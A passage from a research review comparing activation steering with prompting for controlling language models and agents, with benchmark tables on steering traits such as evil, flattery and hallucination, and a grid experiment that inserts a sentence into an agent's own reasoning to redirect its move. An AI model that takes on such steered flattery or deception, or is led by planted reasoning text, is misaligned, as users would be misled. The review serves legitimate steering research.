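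The simplest rule adds a constant vector, which is ordinary activation steering. It explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. But adding the same vector to every activation can't change how the activations differ. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents a story's topic and the second its emotion, and two stories have activations of $(5, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. They differ by 4 in topic and by 1 in emotion. Multiplying the first entry by 0.25 and the second by 4 gives $(1.25, 4)$ and $(0.25, 8)$. The stories now differ by 1 in topic and by 4 in emotion, which makes it easier for later layers to sort them by emotion.

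An affine map,

$$h' = Mh + b,$$

can stretch and shrink differences in this way, and it can also mix entries with one another. It was the simplest rule that nearly reproduced how the second prompt arranged the texts. Stretching without mixing did clearly worse, and a small neural network did only slightly better.

To test whether these rules capture what drives behaviour, the researchers ran each model with the first prompt, used each rule to transform the activation at one layer, and let the model answer. Adding the constant vector moved the answers substantially towards the second task, and each more flexible rule brought them closer. This helps explain why constant vectors can work well on broad goals but still fall short of a prompt. The experiments used short instructions and changed one token, so the results may not apply to a long system prompt with examples.

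### Imitating a prompt token by token

A prompt's effect also varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte generated replies with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same replies through the model without it and measured the instruction's effect on each token as the difference in activations. An instruction to flatter the user changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods push every token equally.

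Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), calculates a separate strength for each token from that token's activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v.$$

If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 at one token and −1 at another, PSR adds $2\alpha v$ at the first and nothing at the second. Unlike the gates described earlier, PSR trains $w$, $b$ and $v$ together so that the steered activations match those the prompt produced. The training data includes only coherent replies in which the prompt worked, so PSR can outperform the average prompted reply. For the same reason, its success is not evidence for Turner and colleagues' conjecture that steering can elicit behaviour that no prompt could.

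The researchers tested three traits: evil, flattery and hallucination. They adjusted each method's strength until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait, out of 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant push trained to match the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
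| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant push trained to match the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Varying the steering strength by token clearly helps when steering a single layer. When all layers are steered, a constant strength works about as well as a varying one, possibly because later layers redistribute the effect to the right tokens. Most of the improvement over difference-of-means steering therefore comes from training the vectors to match the prompt and steering every layer.

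On AxBench, the all-layer version of PSR scored 0.871 and 1.120, higher than prompting in both models. It scored higher because it expressed the concept more strongly, but relevance dropped noticeably in the smaller model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAE features also did much better than before when labelled data guided the choice of feature. They came close to LoRA fine-tuning, but LoRA scored lower than prompting in the original benchmark, at 0.641 and 0.602.

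AxBench counts only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including PSR, on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had larger side effects overall. All-layer PSR raised the concept score in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. These findings are compatible with PSR's win on AxBench, which does not include the added tests. Steering could still be useful where stronger expression matters more than the added side effects. The ranking also depends on how one combines the side effects, and an operator who cares only about mathematics might weigh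 them differently.

### A direct test on an agent's next move

These benchmarks score single replies. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested several interventions on an agent's choice of action. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step it reads the grid, reasons at length and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers cut off the reasoning at some point, forced an immediate choice and checked whether an intervention had changed it to the intended move:

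| Intervention | What it changes | Intended move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards a move | Adds one direction to up to 12 reasoning tokens before the choice | 3.6% |
| Steer in a random direction | Adds a vector of the same length to the same tokens | 3.6% |
| Transplant a few directions | Replaces part of those tokens' activations with values from another decision | 0% |
| Transplant the whole state | Replaces all of those tokens' activations at one layer | 20.8% |
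| Tell the agent to disregard its reasoning | Adds an instruction to the text | 1.0% |

The targeted vector did no better than a random one, so its few successes are no evidence that it represented the move. The whole-state transplant probably did best because it copied everything the model had computed for those tokens at that layer, including any information about the move that is spread over many directions. It changed the move in 25.0% of cases. If these changes had been random, only about a third of them, or 8% of all cases, would have matched the intended move. The transplant still failed in most cases, which makes sense because it left much of the context unchanged. The agent's reasoning had a median length of 1,480 tokens, and the grid and all the earlier reasoning still favoured the original move.

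The 1.0% figure understates what prompting can do. In that test, the researchers had paired the grid from one decision with reasoning from another, and the instruction told the agent to ignore the mismatched reasoning without naming a move. Text that named a move was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence to the agent's reasoning stating that its second choice was "the correct move here". The agent switched to that move in 100% of cases when it had put a probability below 70% on the move it would eventually have made, and in 62.5% when that probability was 95% or more. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

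This sentence reveals the answer, and it is placed in the agent's own reasoning, where an operator's ordinary instructions do not appear. The comparison is still reasonable, because steering towards a particular move also requires knowing which move one wants. The text was much more effective than steering. However, the result covers one model, one set of places to intervene and a forced choice, so it doesn't show how a whole run would end. The researchers also had no steering direction known to work at those tokens. The transplant shows that activations there can influence the move, and a better direction, or one applied earlier in the reasoning, might have worked.

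### Costs before and during a run

A prompt takes up space in the context for the whole run, and long examples also add computation, while a steering vector takes up no context and adds almost no computation. More elaborate steering can also have little effect on speed. *DIAL* (2026) uses a trained adapter with 20.6 million parameters to calculate a new push at every token, and Gemma-2-9B still generated text at 96% to 99% of its normal speed. However, the memory study showed that saving context doesn't always save time.

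Steering takes more work than prompting before the run. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that choosing a strength usually takes hundreds of sampled replies per vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a fairly modest search that tries five strengths at each of two layers, then 11 finer steps around the best one, with five questions per setting. That makes $(10 + 11) \times 5 = 105$ replies if the search doesn't stop early. For an agent, each of these replies could be a complete run with dozens of tool calls. Bao and colleagues avoid this search by training the strength together with the direction. A good prompt also takes trial and error, but the operator can start with one sentence and see at once whether it works.

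Access still favours prompting, because most customers of closed models can change only the prompt.

### Setting a degree and stating a goal

The steering strength $\alpha$ is a number, so an operator can change it in small steps. In a prompt, the operator has only words such as "slightly" or "always", which a model may not treat as evenly spaced. But increasing $\alpha$ doesn't reliably produce more of the behaviour. The autonomy vector, for example, stopped the agent from calling any tools. Most vectors are built from examples that either show the behaviour or don't, so the examples don't define what half as much of it would look like.

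*DIAL* gets intermediate levels from the prompt itself. For each next token, it compares the model's probability without the instruction, $\pi_{\text{plain}}$, with the probability when the instruction is in the prompt, $\pi_{\text{prompted}}$, and combines them:

$$\pi_s \propto \pi_{\text{plain}}^{\,1-s}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,s}.$$

Suppose an agent can either ask its user or act, and it asks 20% of the time without an instruction and 60% with one. If the instruction's strength $s$ is set to 0.5, the agent asks 38% of the time, and at $s = 2$ it asks 90% of the time. Computing this directly requires running the model twice for every token, so the researchers trained the adapter to produce the same result in one pass. With the trained adapter, expression of a concept rose steadily as $s$ increased. The adapter takes the instruction as text, so a new instruction doesn't need a new vector.

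Prompts have a clearer advantage when the goal is new or detailed. An operator can write "refund orders under $50 from the past month, and ask about anything else", but a single vector can't specify the amount, the period and the exception. Heyman and Vandeputte found this problem on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions. Some of its instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a vector for "several sections" can't distinguish two from three. On the remaining instructions, all-layer PSR beat prompting in three of four models. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, PSR handles single instructions rather than full system prompts, so it can't yet replace the prompt of a working agent.

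### Long runs, inspection and side effects

Models can follow instructions less closely as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds, perhaps because the model pays less attention to the original instruction as other text accumulates. Steering can act on every new token, which should help in long runs, but its effect can also fade. In the 20-turn test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the share of good replies fell from 52% to 37% with the strongest existing steering method, a slightly larger relative decline than with the system prompt. An operator can also repeat the instruction during a run, though this uses more context.

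A reviewer can understand an instruction by reading the prompt, but can't tell whether it will work. In the grid experiment, the instruction to disregard the reasoning was clear, yet it changed the agent's move in only 5.8% of cases. A steering vector has to be tested even to find out which behaviour it encourages, because its name may be wrong.

The evidence on side effects is mixed, though the better evidence favours prompting. Seven papers in Wehner and colleagues' survey compared the loss of general abilities under steering and prompting. Steering did better in four, equally well in one and worse in two. Yang and colleagues' comparison, which favours prompting, is stronger evidence than these papers because it tested many methods under the same conditions, whereas the seven papers were mostly about steering. Braun and colleagues found that prompting, unlike strong steering, had a negligible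 effect on the quality of summaries.

Side effects may be worse in text unlike the examples used to build the vector. When Yang and colleagues switched the requests from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the steered model often still expressed the concept, but the relevance and fluency of its answers tended to fall further than in English. An agent's context is full of error messages, code and tool results, so a vector built from ordinary chat could have a similar problem. Steering fewer tokens may help. Bao and colleagues trained vectors to be applied to only a few tokens of the prompt, and these scored higher on AxBench than vectors applied throughout.

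### Using both

An operator doesn't have to choose. Heyman and Vandeputte combined an instruction in the prompt with single-layer PSR on IFEval. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, and the last column gives the coherence of the replies out of 100:

| Model | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both | Coherence, prompt alone and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | 84.6, 82.2 |
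| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | 88.6, 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 81.5, 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | 94.8, 94.6 |

Combining steering with prompting worked better than either method alone in every model, including the three where steering alone did worse than prompting. In Gemma-2-9B, the combination roughly halved the share of instructions the model failed to follow, with almost no loss of coherence. A likely reason is that the prompt supplies the details and the vector makes the model give them more weight.

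Adding a prompt can also reduce the steering strength needed. Braun and colleagues shifted the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by about 0.5 in either direction with a steering strength of 0.5 and a matching prompt, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. They found that moderate steering with a prompt gave the best balance of control and quality. Since strong steering causes most of the damage, the lower strength is a practical reason to use both.

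The results on agents support the same conclusion, but less decisively. Adding steering to written workflows usually improved results a little, and adding a prompt that encouraged searching raised a steered agent's accuracy on obscure questions by only two points. Researchers also tune a combination in two rounds and the prompt alone in one, so some of the combination's advantage might disappear if they spent the same effort on a better prompt.

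### A fair comparison for agents

Suppose we want an agent to ask its user before it does anything irreversible. A fair test would compare the unmodified agent, a prompt, a steering vector and a combination of the two on the same tasks. Each method would be tuned with the same number of complete practice runs, say 100. The combination would get 100 runs in total, not 100 for each part. Tuning the prompt should include trying different wording, examples and reminders during the run, because steering also acts throughout the run.

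The methods should then face each other at an equal loss of general ability, much as Heyman and Vandeputte compared replies at equal coherence. Invented numbers show why. Suppose the unmodified agent completes 90% of ordinary tasks:

| Method | Asks before irreversible actions | Completes ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 70% | 86% |
| Vector, $\alpha = 1$ | 60% | 88% |
| Vector, $\alpha = 2$ | 80% | 80% |

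The vector has the highest rate of asking, but at $\alpha = 2$ it lowers ordinary success by ten points, while the prompt lowers it by four. If we interpolate between the two strengths, a vector that also lowered success by four points would make the agent ask about 65% of the time, so the prompt is better at that level of loss. An operator willing to lose ten points might still prefer the vector, so the study should publish the whole curve, as Yang and colleagues do. It should also report each ability separately as well as any average, because a small average loss can hide a large loss in one ability, such as writing code.

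Finally, every run should continue until the agent finishes or reaches its limit, with tools that respond to its actions. A forced choice, as in the grid experiment, can show that an intervention changed one move, but not whether an agent that asked a question at step 4 used the answer at step 12, or asked so often that its user stopped reading the questions.
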